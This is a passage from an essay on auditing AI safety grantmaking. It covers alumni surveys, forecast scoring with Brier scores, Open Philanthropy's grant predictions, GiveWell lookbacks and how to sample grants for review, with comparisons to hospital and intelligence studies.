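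MATS, which pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors, got a much better response to its survey than AI Safety Camp did. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes answered, 46% of the total. MATS reported that 78% of them were working on alignment. Depending on what the other alumni were doing, the share among all alumni could be anything from 36% to 90%. Of those who answered, 78% also said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, a figure that combines two very different claims. Thomas-Walters was most struck that 30% of alumni would have taken part without any stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field anyway.

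MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and received 123 replies, but its analysis gives no response rate. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and suggests treating the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect. The analysis is also inconsistent about the benefits alumni named, ranking new skills below connections and a stronger CV in the text but first in the table.

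Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the applicants a programme only just accepted with those it only just rejected, a method called regression discontinuity design. The two groups should be almost equally promising, so any later difference in their careers would mostly reflect the programme's effect. Programmes already have applicants' scores, and anyone can look up whether a person now works at a safety organisation. The main difficulty is that a cohort of 12 to 60 people has few applicants near the cut-off, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

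Someone who works with ML4Good, another training programme, raised a more basic objection. They said the programme may take 15 people but exists mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A comparison at the cut-off would measure the effect on the fifteenth person. This limits the study, but it would still show whether the other places are worth paying for. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that his programme aims mostly to get talented people into the field faster. The same comparison could also test that by measuring how long each group took to find a first job.

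Two programmes could also each report the same person as a success, and adding up their figures would then exaggerate how much the field had grown. Christopher Clay went through the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 139 (21%) had attended more than one.

Thomas-Walters's post about the audit quickly led ML4Good to publish an impact assessment it had written for a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and ML4Good said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

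### Reviews that stay private

Sempere was surprised that neither the Long-Term Future Fund nor one of its large donors had already done a review like his. A search in December 2026 found no other public review of a whole round of the fund's grants. The 23 grants he reviewed are less than 3% of the grants the fund made.

According to a manager who replied to Nicolae, grantees sent progress reports every six months, so the fund had plenty of material for such a review. Another manager had planned to review a past grant when the grantee applied again, because the review would then affect a real decision. This is a good use of limited time, but people whose projects have collapsed are less likely to apply again, so the fund would tend to miss its worst results.

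During the 2024 dispute over the video game, a manager agreed that the fund should publish more reviews of its past grants. The manager wrote that the fund had commissioned some work of this kind but had been unhappy with the results. The manager hoped to find a better approach and thought it should be a priority for the following six months. The search in December 2026 found neither the commissioned work nor a replacement, and the fund had closed by then.

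The manager didn't explain what was wrong with the commissioned work. If it was careless, the fund may have been right not to publish it, since a bad review can hurt grantees for no good reason. But outsiders can't tell whether a funder withheld a review because of its quality or its conclusions. If funders announced a review and its method before it began, people could at least ask what became of it.

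Kidd wrote that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never shared the results. He suspected that its staff could evaluate such work better than independent evaluators, because judging AI safety work takes technical knowledge that few people have. Another commenter objected that people in almost every field trust outside evaluations more than internal ones. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be best and said he would have funded one himself if not for the conflict of interest.

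Funders currently get whatever data each applicant chooses to collect. After a 2026 round of grants for programmes that help people find high-impact careers, Coefficient Giving said that applicants varied widely in how they tracked their results. It was considering a project to set clearer standards.

### Why results are easier to see in global health

Formal reviews of past grants are also new in global health, where donors tend to expect more rigour. GiveWell, which researches health charities and directs donations to them, began in 2007 but didn't publish its first two reviews, which it calls "lookbacks", until July 2025. GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, said in its public webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that, as far as he knew, such systematic comparisons of expected and actual results were "extremely rare" among funders.

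GiveWell's first two reviews had opposite results, according to *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025). One covered a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays small sums to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring children to be vaccinated. GiveWell had expected the grant to prevent 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, mainly because the cost per child was about $20 instead of $40. The other covered a grant to Helen Keller Intl for vitamin A supplements in five Nigerian states. GiveWell lowered its estimate for that grant from 2,200 deaths prevented to 450, because new data suggested that fewer children lacked vitamin A than it had thought and that more of them would have received supplements anyway.

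GiveWell chose these two grants because they were large or otherwise important, enough time had passed, and the findings could inform upcoming decisions. Because it neither reviewed every grant in a round nor drew a sample, the reviews can't show how often its grants fall short. The reviews also contained mistakes. Twelve days after publishing them, GiveWell found that it had underestimated the deaths prevented by all of its funding for New Incentives, and raised its estimate from about 27,000 to about 45,000. By comparison, two significant errors in a set of quick searches don't seem unusual.

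A later review, of a programme that installs chlorine dispensers at water points, shows how misleading a grantee's own data can be. GiveWell had expected about half of the people nearby to chlorinate their water, and the charity's routine monitoring raised no concerns. Then a separate study in Kenya found much lower use. GiveWell paid an outside group to collect data in the same places under the same written procedure, and concluded that only about a third as many people as expected were using the dispensers. Most of the gap arose because the charity's staff had not followed the procedure, for example when choosing which households to visit. This happened even though the charity was well run and was measuring something that a simple test can detect. Nobody has made a similar check of the accounts that Alexander collected, or of most of what AI safety programmes publish.

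A reviewer in global health can count vaccinated children or test water for chlorine, then use earlier randomised trials to estimate how many deaths this prevents. Neither GiveWell nor an AI safety funder can observe harm that didn't happen, but GiveWell has good evidence that vaccinations save lives, and deaths are common enough to measure. Nobody has comparable evidence that a research paper or a new researcher lowers the risk from AI.

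People often disagree about whether a result was good. Kidd gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Some people in the community think it made AI safer, and others think it did harm by making the models more useful and speeding up the industry. A review could prove that a grant had advanced this method without settling whether the grant was a success.

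The Long-Term Future Fund manager who had approved the video game told donors who wanted GiveWell's level of rigour not to give to the fund because of such differences. That is a fair warning about estimates of overall impact, but a weaker excuse for not checking whether grantees delivered what they had promised, which is no harder to observe in AI safety than in global health.

Some health grants are about as hard to judge as AI policy work. GiveWell also reviewed five programmes, worth about $45 million in total, that helped governments run their health services better. It concluded that the grants had broadly met their aims and that it would make them again. Coverage had risen and officials spoke well of the grantees. But GiveWell was highly uncertain, because it couldn't know what the governments would have done without the help. The programmes were also even harder to evaluate than GiveWell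 had expected, because data sources disagreed and COVID-19 had disrupted some plans.

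## What do forecasts written at the time of a grant show?

When Sempere judged the Long-Term Future Fund's grants in 2021, he had to work out what its managers had expected two years earlier. A pre-registered forecast makes that unnecessary because it records a prediction, with a probability and a deadline, before anyone knows the result. With a probability on record, such as the 20% in the invented registry entry about Singapore, neither the funder nor its critics can later misstate how likely success seemed.

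*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) lists reasons for recording forecasts, taken from an internal Open Philanthropy document by Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser. One is that staff easily forget what they expected of a grantee, and how confidently, unless they wrote it down. Another is that a phrase like "seems likely" could mean a 55% chance or a 90% chance.

### What makes a forecast scorable

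To be scored, a forecast needs a probability, a deadline and an event that someone else could check. Many forecasts lack at least one of these. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts about events ten or more years ahead and found that many were too imprecise to judge.

Open Philanthropy's early AI safety grants include both scorable and unscorable predictions. When it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that there was "a strong chance" it would renew the grant the next year. It renewed the grant, but nobody can score the prediction because "strong" could mean 60% or 95%. For its 2017 grant to OpenAI, the most disputed in the community's history, Open Philanthropy listed questions to ask later, such as whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did. It gave no probabilities, so there is no public forecast to score.

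Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* records a forecast for a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to start a research centre under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. It gave a 50% chance that two years later the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

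This forecast has a number and a date, and anyone with the accounts could check the spending. The centre's reputation is harder to check, since a favourable opinion from one adviser would be enough. Two separate forecasts would have been better, because if the combined one proved false, a reader wouldn't know whether the centre had grown too slowly or made a poor impression.

### Calibration and the Brier score

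Suppose a grantmaker writes four forecasts about a new research group. Their Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group hires two researchers by June | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| It publishes a paper by December | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
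| We want to renew the grant after a year | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| The director leaves within a year | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.50, so the score is 0.50 / 4 = 0.125. Scores range from 0 for perfect foresight to 1 for being certain and wrong every time, so lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time always scores 0.25, because each gap is 0.5 whatever happens. Confident mistakes raise the score a lot. If the grantmaker had given the renewal a 90% chance, the squared gap for that forecast would have been 0.81 and the overall score 0.24, barely better than forecasting 50% all four times.

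Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Four forecasts are far too few to measure it. With a hundred or more, someone can group forecasts with similar probabilities and check, for example, whether events given about a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In the next example, three grantmakers each forecast the same 100 events, half of which happen. Ben and Chloe can tell which 50 events are more likely. Of those, 40 happen, compared with 10 of the other 50.

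| Grantmaker | Forecast for the 50 likelier events | Forecast for the other 50 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Chloe | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts would help anyone choose between projects, because they separate likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasters call this ability resolution. Chloe has as much resolution as Ben, and she scores better than Ana despite being badly overconfident.

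### Open Philanthropy's 2,850 forecasts

Open Philanthropy has published a large analysis of its own grant forecasts. The analysis covers all of the funder's causes, including farm animal welfare and global health, but gives no separate result for AI.

As Prieto describes the procedure, a staff member who investigates a grant writes an internal case for it on a form with an optional table for forecasts. Once Open Philanthropy approves the grant, the forecasts go into a database. The investigator scores them when the grant comes up for renewal. If it doesn't come up for renewal, Open Philanthropy asks the investigator to score the forecasts after their deadlines pass. Investigators can see charts of their own calibration.

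Open Philanthropy staff wrote an average of about one forecast per $1 million granted, most of them in seconds or minutes. One forecast was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by January 2018. Another was an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant.

By 16 March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 were due, and had scored 743 as true or false. A forecast on the border between two bands counts in the lower one, so a 90% forecast belongs to the 80% to 90% band.

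| Stated probability | Forecasts scored | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

The share of forecasts that came true rises with the stated probability, except at the very top. The eight forecasts above 90% came true only slightly more than half the time, and Prieto advised staff to lower predictions that feel almost certain. Eight is a small sample, but if each forecast had really had a 95% chance, the probability of three or more failing would have been less than 1%, so some overconfidence is likely. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because this band stood out as the strangest of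 ten. Prieto warned that all of these findings came from exploring the data, not from testing hypotheses chosen beforehand.

The Brier score for all 743 forecasts was 0.217, compared with 0.250 for always saying 50%. In a set of slides from the same month, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, split the score into three parts:

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

The 0.004 measures miscalibration, and it is tiny. The 0.037 measures resolution, which could have been as high as 0.25 (Ben's was 0.09). The 0.250 measures how uncertain the events were, and it is at its maximum because about half of them happened. So the probabilities Open Philanthropy's staff gave roughly matched how often the events happened, but the staff were not very good at telling which projects would meet their milestones.

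Muehlhauser suspected that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, while resolution takes research into each question. If so, better scores would take much more time per forecast, and Prieto was unsure whether they would be worth the extra time. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored about the same as Open Philanthropy's staff (0.21). Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, averaged 0.150. But both groups answered different questions from the staff and could revise their forecasts as news came in, while the staff forecast only once.

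Staff make forecasts partly because they hope that scoring them will improve their judgement. The slides report no sign that accuracy was rising over time.

### The forecasts nobody scored

This record also has a selection problem. Of the 1,345 forecasts that were due, 602 (45%) had no verdict. Staff had marked 115 of these as not assessed, and the other 487 were overdue. A further 57 forecasts had no end date, so they could come true but could never be proved false.

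Most of the overdue forecasts were overdue because the grant was still active and might come up for renewal. Prieto warned against treating them as a random sample of all the forecasts. They could easily differ from the rest, since active grants may be doing better or worse than ones that have ended.

The 487 overdue forecasts would have to be a good deal worse than the scored ones to cancel out the staff's modest success, which seems unlikely but not out of the question. If their average squared gap were 0.30, all the forecasts together would score 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. For comparison, a grantmaker who gave 70% to events that happen half the time would score 0.29.

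Of the 115 forecasts marked as not assessed, some were too vague to judge, some would have taken too much work to check, and others depended on a condition that was never met or a grant that Open Philanthropy did not make. Open Philanthropy had no count for each group. Leaving out forecasts whose condition was not met is harmless, but leaving out those that were hard to check probably makes simple events, such as hires, overrepresented among the assessed forecasts.

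Selection began even earlier, because investigators chose what to predict and may have picked events that were easy to forecast. One sign is that forecasts with long deadlines were about as accurate as those with short ones, although the distant future should be harder to predict. Prieto attributes this to staff avoiding long-range questions that looked hopeless. But staff do not seem to have padded their records with near-certainties, since only 52 of the 743 scored forecasts were in the top or bottom band.

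Only about 2% of the forecasts were about something going wrong, although the form advised staff to look through their write-ups for worries as well as expectations. Investigators asking colleagues to approve a grant have an obvious reason to write about what it might achieve. Because staff logged forecasts only after approval, the record can't show whether Open Philanthropy was right to turn projects down.

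The investigator who made a forecast usually scored it too. This matters little for a question such as whether a group hired two people, but more for another of Prieto's examples, a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. Prieto worried that people could score their own forecasts too generously without noticing. Outside scorers would help, but many grants are confidential, outsiders would need a lot of background, and persistent questions from strangers could annoy grantees.

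### Right about the milestone, wrong about the strategy

Even if none of these problems existed and Open Philanthropy had scored every forecast fairly, readers would still not know whether it had funded the right projects.

Open Philanthropy funded the Berkeley centre, for example, hoping it would draw more researchers into AI safety and make the subject a respected part of computer science. The forecast was about the centre's spending and its reputation with one adviser. A centre could meet both conditions even if most of its researchers would have worked on safety anyway. And if it did bring in new people, their work still might not reduce the danger from AI.

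Forecasts of renewals are weaker still, because the funder decides the result. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* explains why the funder renewed MIRI's grant sooner than expected and made it much larger. An outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed one piece of MIRI's work very positively. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. But its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. If the "strong chance" of renewal had been a forecast of 80%, it would have earned a good score of 0.04, which a reader could have mistaken for evidence that the research was going well.

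Before the 2016 review, MIRI itself predicted that reviewers were relatively unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not it had made real progress. The reviewers were mostly unimpressed, as MIRI had forecast, but by its own account this was no evidence either way about its research. A forecast can test a strategy only if the predicted outcome is more likely when the strategy is working than when it isn't.

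One question Open Philanthropy planned to ask later about its OpenAI grant was whether OpenAI would still be among the few leading AI research groups. A confident yes would have scored very well. But critics of the grant see OpenAI's success as part of the harm, so supporters and critics would both have cited the same correct forecast.

Prieto wrote in the slides that good foresight is not the same as good decisions, partly because an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance. A Brier score counts every forecast equally. Suppose an investigator gives 80% to each of 19 minor milestones and 90% to the one result that would justify the grant. If all the milestones happen but that result doesn't, the score is 0.08, which looks excellent even though the grant failed.

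Prieto also wrote that not everyone at Open Philanthropy found the forecasts valuable, because they had little connection to decisions, and suggested that staff might do better to forecast fewer details of grants and more questions about broad strategy. Those forecasts would be more relevant but probably harder to score. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser, 2016) contrasts grants that depend on fairly tangible results in the near future, such as campaigns for criminal justice reform, with work that depends on more speculative forecasts. AI safety work mostly depends on speculative forecasts.

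Forecasts can get closer to a project's value by predicting how it will later be judged. *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* proposes that forecasters predict what evaluators will say about a project some years after a funder pays for it. Forecasters could predict whether evaluators will think the project was worth the money, and a funder could compare predictions for several projects before choosing one. But somebody would have to evaluate at least some of the projects, and AI safety funders have published very few evaluations. The evaluators might also share the funder's assumptions about what helps, in which case the forecasters would learn to predict those assumptions.

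### Who has published scores since 2022

A search in December 2026 found no update to Open Philanthropy's analysis and no breakdown for its AI grants. The funder must have had such a breakdown in 2022, because Prieto reported that three-quarters of its focus areas scored better than 0.25, the score someone would get by always saying 50%. Outsiders can't tell whether AI was in the quarter that didn't.

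An update could include more than 1,000 forecasts that must have come due since March 2022. At that point, 1,448 of the 2,850 forecasts were not yet due, but only 13% of the 2,850, or about 370, looked four or more years ahead.

In 2024 the funder had two full-time forecasting staff, who made grants to outside forecasting projects and ran the internal system. Tereick (2024) wrote in *New Grantmaking Program* that the internal work would be less public but that the team would occasionally publish what it learned. The fund for outside projects closed on 30 March 2026, though some forecasting grants continue through other programmes. Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, still says on the fund's page that its grantmakers often predict grant outcomes, but it has not announced who now looks after those predictions.

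Outsiders have occasionally forecast the funder's decisions. In Metaculus' *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021), 27 people predicted its spending on AI risk for that year. Their median was $50.3 million. The actual figure was $64.1 million, within the range they gave a 50% chance of containing it ($30.5 million to $95.6 million). These forecasts were only about the amount, so they don't show whether Open Philanthropy spent it well.

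The same search found no other AI safety funder or organisation that publishes scored forecasts about its own decisions. Some have made similar predictions. The Long-Term Future Fund estimated that David Krueger's students would save six months to a year, but it attached no probability to the estimate. Its managers also scored grants from −5 to +5, but these scores measured how good a grant looked, not how likely any event was.

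The nearest comparison is GiveWell, which publishes forecasts on its grant pages. According to GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), its researchers made 660 grant forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and 198 had results by the time of the analysis. As with Open Philanthropy's forecasts, events they thought unlikely happened slightly more often than they predicted, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. For instance, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but a quarter of those events happened. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about how long things would take. It planned to repeat the analysis every year and train its researchers in forecasting.

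GiveWell's forecasts are often more directly about a grant's value than Open Philanthropy's examples are, but they can still go unscored. In January 2022, GiveWell made a grant for chlorine dispensers and gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, it would estimate the programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as handing out cash. When the date came, GiveWell had too little new data to update its estimate, so it left the forecast open. GiveWell had put around $65 million into the programme, and a later review found that the dispensers had only about a third as many users as expected. An analysis limited to forecasts resolved on time would have left out this forecast, which was one of the most important.

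People in AI safety much more often publish forecasts about AI progress, which are easier to score because many people can answer the same questions and the results are usually public. A commenter on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* described the results of one such survey, which was followed by a 2026 edition. People who expected transformative AI before 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Some readers saw the high ranking of two well-known forecasters as a reason to listen to them, but the commenter thought there were too few questions to conclude much. Even a long record of such forecasts would show only who understands where AI is heading, and a funder who understands that could still fund the wrong projects.

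## How can decisions be sampled fairly, and how many are enough?

An auditor rarely has time to review every decision on a long list. Systematic sampling means choosing cases at random or by a fixed rule, regardless of how they turned out, so that the reviewed cases can represent the rest. For example, the auditor could take every eighth grant in date order or draw names from a hat, but choosing the grants that people have complained about would not be systematic sampling.

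The Long-Term Future Fund is a good test case. It made about 820 grants, most of them small, and the only public review of whole rounds covered 23 grants.

### An audit in seven steps

1. Fix the list, and publish it before anyone looks up results. It should cover a set period and include private grants, at least by number and size. The public list can give a failure rate only for public grants, and it leaves out grantees who asked for privacy. Refusals can go on a second list.

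2. Divide the list by type and size. Otherwise a sample can fill up with grants that hardly matter. Manifund, for example, made more than a quarter of the AI safety grants that its own bulletin counts for 2025 but gave only about 1% of the money. An auditor who drew from all the grants with equal chances would spend the same large share of the reviews on that 1%.

3. Include every very large decision, along with any that people suspect of being a great success or a disaster. There are too few of these to leave to luck.

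4. Draw the rest at random, by a method announced in advance. The auditor could, for instance, promise to start a random-number generator from next week's lottery result, so that nobody can redraw until the sample looks right. A grant that proves hard to investigate stays in the sample, because swapping it for an easier one would bring selection back.

5. Have reviewers judge the original reasoning before they see the result. Someone else splits each file in two, with the application and the funder's notes in one part and everything that happened later in the other. The reviewer rates the decision from the first part, writes down how likely success seemed, and only then opens the second. Telling reviewers to ignore the result isn't enough, since most of Baron and Hershey's subjects who thought outcomes shouldn't count let them count anyway.

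6. Use two reviewers who work separately, and report how often they agreed before they discussed their differences. Two people who each called 30% of grants successes at random would agree 58% of the time, so 70% agreement would be poor.

7. Report the cases nobody could assess, and give the success rate twice, once counting them all as failures and once counting them all as successes.

The fifth step is the hardest to carry out. In such a small field, a competent reviewer will already know how some of the projects ended. Reviewers can at least state which cases they recognised, and the auditor can check whether they rated those cases differently from the others.

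The step also needs a record of the reasoning. Giving What We Can recommended the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 but concluded that the fund should significantly improve the quantity, diversity and quality of its recorded reasons for grants. If a file contains only one sentence, the reviewers should report that they found no reasoning to judge. They should not ask the grantmaker to reconstruct it years later, because that would mostly test memory.

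### What 100 grants can show

Suppose the auditor simply draws 100 of the 820 grants at random, and 30 turn out to have succeeded. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) × √(720 / 819) = 0.084

The first square root measures how much the success rate varies from one random sample of 100 to another. The second shrinks the margin a little because the auditor has seen an eighth of the list and only the other 720 grants are uncertain. Multiplying by 1.96 makes the margin wide enough that the range will contain the true rate for about 95 samples out of 100. The margin is about 8 percentage points either way, so the fund's true success rate probably lies between 22% and 38%.

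That is precise enough to rule out both the claim that nearly all the grants failed and the claim that most succeeded, but not to distinguish a fund with a 28% success rate from one with 33%.

The length of the list hardly matters. A sample of 100 from the 4,500 grants in the Trace database would have a margin of 9 points. The number of reviews matters much more, though each extra one helps less than the one before:

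| Grants reviewed, out of 820 | Margin of error if 30% succeed | Chance of missing all of any eight particular grants |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points | 60% |
| 100 | 8 points | 35% |
| 200 | 6 points | 11% |
| 400 | 3 points | Under 1% |

Comparing two success rates takes more cases than estimating one. If the auditor reviewed 50 research grants and 50 training grants, the margin of error on the difference between their success rates would be about 18 points, so an observed gap of 10 points would be weak evidence of a real difference. An audit of 100 grants can give a decent estimate of the overall success rate, but it can't also rank six types of grant or five grantmakers.

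All these margins assume that the reviewers reach a verdict on every case. Sempere, who relied on quick searches, couldn't judge 26% of his cases. If 26 of 100 sampled grants were unclear and 30 were judged successful, the sample's success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 56%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is 26 points wide, compared with 17 points for sampling error alone. An auditor choosing between 200 quick searches and 100 thorough investigations should probably do the 100 investigations.

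### When eight grants carry most of the value

A success rate counts large and small successes equally. But EA Funds tells donors to the Long-Term Future Fund's successor that they should expect most grants to return little or nothing, and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest. If the old fund's grants followed the same pattern, a random sample could estimate the success rate well but the total value very badly.

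Suppose eight of the 820 grants carry 80% of the value, 10% each. The chance that a random sample of 100 misses all eight is:

(720/820) × (719/819) × … × (713/813) = 0.35

The first fraction is the chance that the first of the eight is among the 720 grants left out. The second is the chance that the next one is too, and so on.

To estimate the total, the auditor multiplies the value found in the sample by 8.2, because each sampled grant represents 8.2 grants on the list. About 35% of the time, the sample contains none of the eight, and the estimate is roughly a fifth of the true total. About 39% of the time, it contains one of them, and the estimate is about right, though the auditor can't know this. The other 25% of the time, it contains two or more, and the estimate is nearly double the true total or even higher.

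A bigger sample is a poor remedy. The auditor would need to review about 255 of the 820 grants to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the eight, and 815 to have the same chance of including all eight.

Listing the suspected large successes separately works much better. Before sampling, the auditor asks fund managers, grantees and outside researchers which grants might have mattered most, for good or ill. Suppose the nominated grants and the largest grants by money total 20. The auditor reviews all 20 and draws 80 at random from the other 800, for the same total of 100 reviews.

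The two groups need different weights because each of the 20 represents only itself, while each of the 80 represents ten decisions. If 12 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 succeeded, the estimate for the whole list is (12 + 240) / 820, or 31%. Counting 36 successes in 100 reviews would overstate it at 36%. A critic would need the same correction for famous cases, but the auditor knows the chance of selection, having set it. The margin of error grows slightly, to about 9 points.

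Suppose the 20 include six of the eight great successes. The auditor is certain to see those six, instead of one on average. The random sample still misses both of the others 81% of the time, but when it does, the estimate of total value is about 80% of the true total instead of 20%. If one of the two is among the 80, the auditor will multiply its value by ten and overestimate the total, so it would be sensible to publish the estimate with and without it.

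A separate list will miss any success that nobody suspects. People will nominate the grants they remember, which reintroduces selective attention. If a conversation turned someone into an important researcher, that researcher may be the only person who would think to nominate it. Asking all the grantees, not only the managers, should help.

The list also doesn't show what the eight grants were worth. If an auditor credits the fund with most of what a now-famous organisation achieved after an early $30,000 grant, that one judgement could outweigh the other 99 reviews. A reader who thinks the organisation would have found the money elsewhere will get a very different total from the same audit, and a larger sample won't settle that disagreement.

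A random sample can also miss seriously harmful grants. If a sample of 100 from the list of 820 contained none, the list could still include as many as 22, because the sample would have a better than one in 20 chance of missing them all. The nominations should therefore include suspected disasters too.

A commenter on Nicolae's post about the $100,000 video game wanted funders to label long-shot grants in advance, so that nobody could pick out the "hits" afterwards to flatter or embarrass the fund. Labels written at the time of the grant would be better than nominations made years later, provided the funder could use only a few. An auditor could also test the funder's foresight by counting how many of the great successes had carried the label.

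### What a random sample of hospital records found

Hospitals have long relied on staff to report accidents, much as the AI safety community relies on organisations to publish their own mistakes. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) tested how much such reports miss. They randomly sampled 795 records of adults who had stayed more than 24 hours at three large US hospitals in October 2004, and looked for injuries from medical care in three ways.

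The first method was to check each hospital's voluntary reports. The second was a set of Patient Safety Indicators, which a computer applies to the billing and diagnosis codes recorded at discharge. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, in which trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search a patient's record for "triggers" such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote. When they find one, they check whether care injured the patient, and a physician has to approve the finding. The same four reviewers and two physicians covered all three hospitals.

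| Method | Injuries found | Share | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 90% | 4 |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 9% | 4 |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% | 0 |
| Total | 393 | 100% | 8 |

Medical care had injured patients in a third of admissions, though 227 of the 393 injuries were temporary and in the mildest category. The hospitals had well-established safety programmes that had received outside recognition.

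The three counts add up to the total, so no injury appears under two methods. The structured review therefore missed 39 injuries that another method caught, including half of the deaths. A second method helped most with the rarest and worst cases, which is also the argument for listing suspected disasters separately.

At one hospital, a physician-led team also reviewed everything on file about the sampled patients. Measured against that review, the trigger tool identified 94.9% of the injured patients with no false positives, while the voluntary reports identified none of them.

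There are two reasons to discount the headline figure. All ten authors had ties to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the tool and paid for part of the study. They also counted injuries that no one could have prevented, which made the total larger than in earlier research. But a patient-safety page from AHRQ, the US agency whose own indicators did so badly in this study, describes the agreement between the tool's reviewers as excellent.

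80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism report their mistakes voluntarily, and this study is a good reason not to estimate failure rates from their mistakes pages. But the 1% figure shouldn't be applied to those pages, because nobody has measured what share of AI safety organisations' mistakes reaches such a page.

The two-stage method could work for grants too. A junior reviewer could check each sampled grant for triggers such as a missing progress report, a changed purpose or no public output, and pass the flagged ones to an expert. The expert should also review some unflagged grants to find out what the triggers miss.

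But grant files contain much less information than hospital records. Nurses and doctors write notes throughout a patient's stay whether or not anything goes wrong, and an injury usually shows within days. A grantee writes a progress report every six months, and it may take years to learn whether the work was any good. Classen and colleagues' reviewers also read about the treatment and its result together, and didn't judge whether the treatment had been a reasonable choice. The study therefore supports random selection and structured review, but it doesn't show whether hiding the results from reviewers works.

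### Scoring every forecast from an intelligence unit

Intelligence agencies, like funders, often have to defend themselves over a few notorious failures. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) instead looked at everything predicted by one unit, the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Its 15 analysts wrote reports for senior officials. In internal versions of these reports, they gave each forecast a probability on a scale from 0 to 10, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

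Mandel and Barnes drew no sample. They started from every judgement in the reports from March 2005 to December 2011 and published how many they dropped at each stage:

| Stage | Judgements left |
|---|---|
| All judgements, with repeats removed | 3,881 |
| Forecasts that didn't depend on an "if" | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear result | 1,562 |
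| Forecasts by single analysts, with complete data | 1,514 |

Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened. They coded separate sets of forecasts, except for 50 that both coded, and they agreed on 90% of those 50.

The 1,514 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074. Forecasting the overall rate at which the predicted events happened every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their main fault was too little confidence, especially on hard questions and those that mattered most to policy. Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts scored 0.217, but its staff were answering different questions, so the gap doesn't show that they were worse forecasters.

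Mandel and Barnes then checked whether the exclusions had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. In about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, the result was ambiguous, usually because the forecast had been too vague. Including these with partial scores (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in place of 0 or 1) raised the Brier score to 0.090. Some other forecasts had no number because the analyst had written only "could" or "might". Treating those words as a 50% chance gave a score of 0.097.

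These assumptions are moderate, but the conclusion holds under a much harsher one. The excluded forecasts would have to average 0.55, about as bad as giving a 74% chance to events that never happen, to bring the whole set of 2,315 down to the level of someone who always gave the overall rate. Open Philanthropy's record would fall to that level under a much milder assumption about its overdue forecasts.

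The score may also have been good because the questions were easy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study by the same researchers, looked at 3,622 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" and found similar accuracy. The forecasts that analysts had singled out as key judgements were as accurate as the rest. But only 2,013 of the forecasts (56%) could be scored, so the accuracy of the other 44% is unknown.

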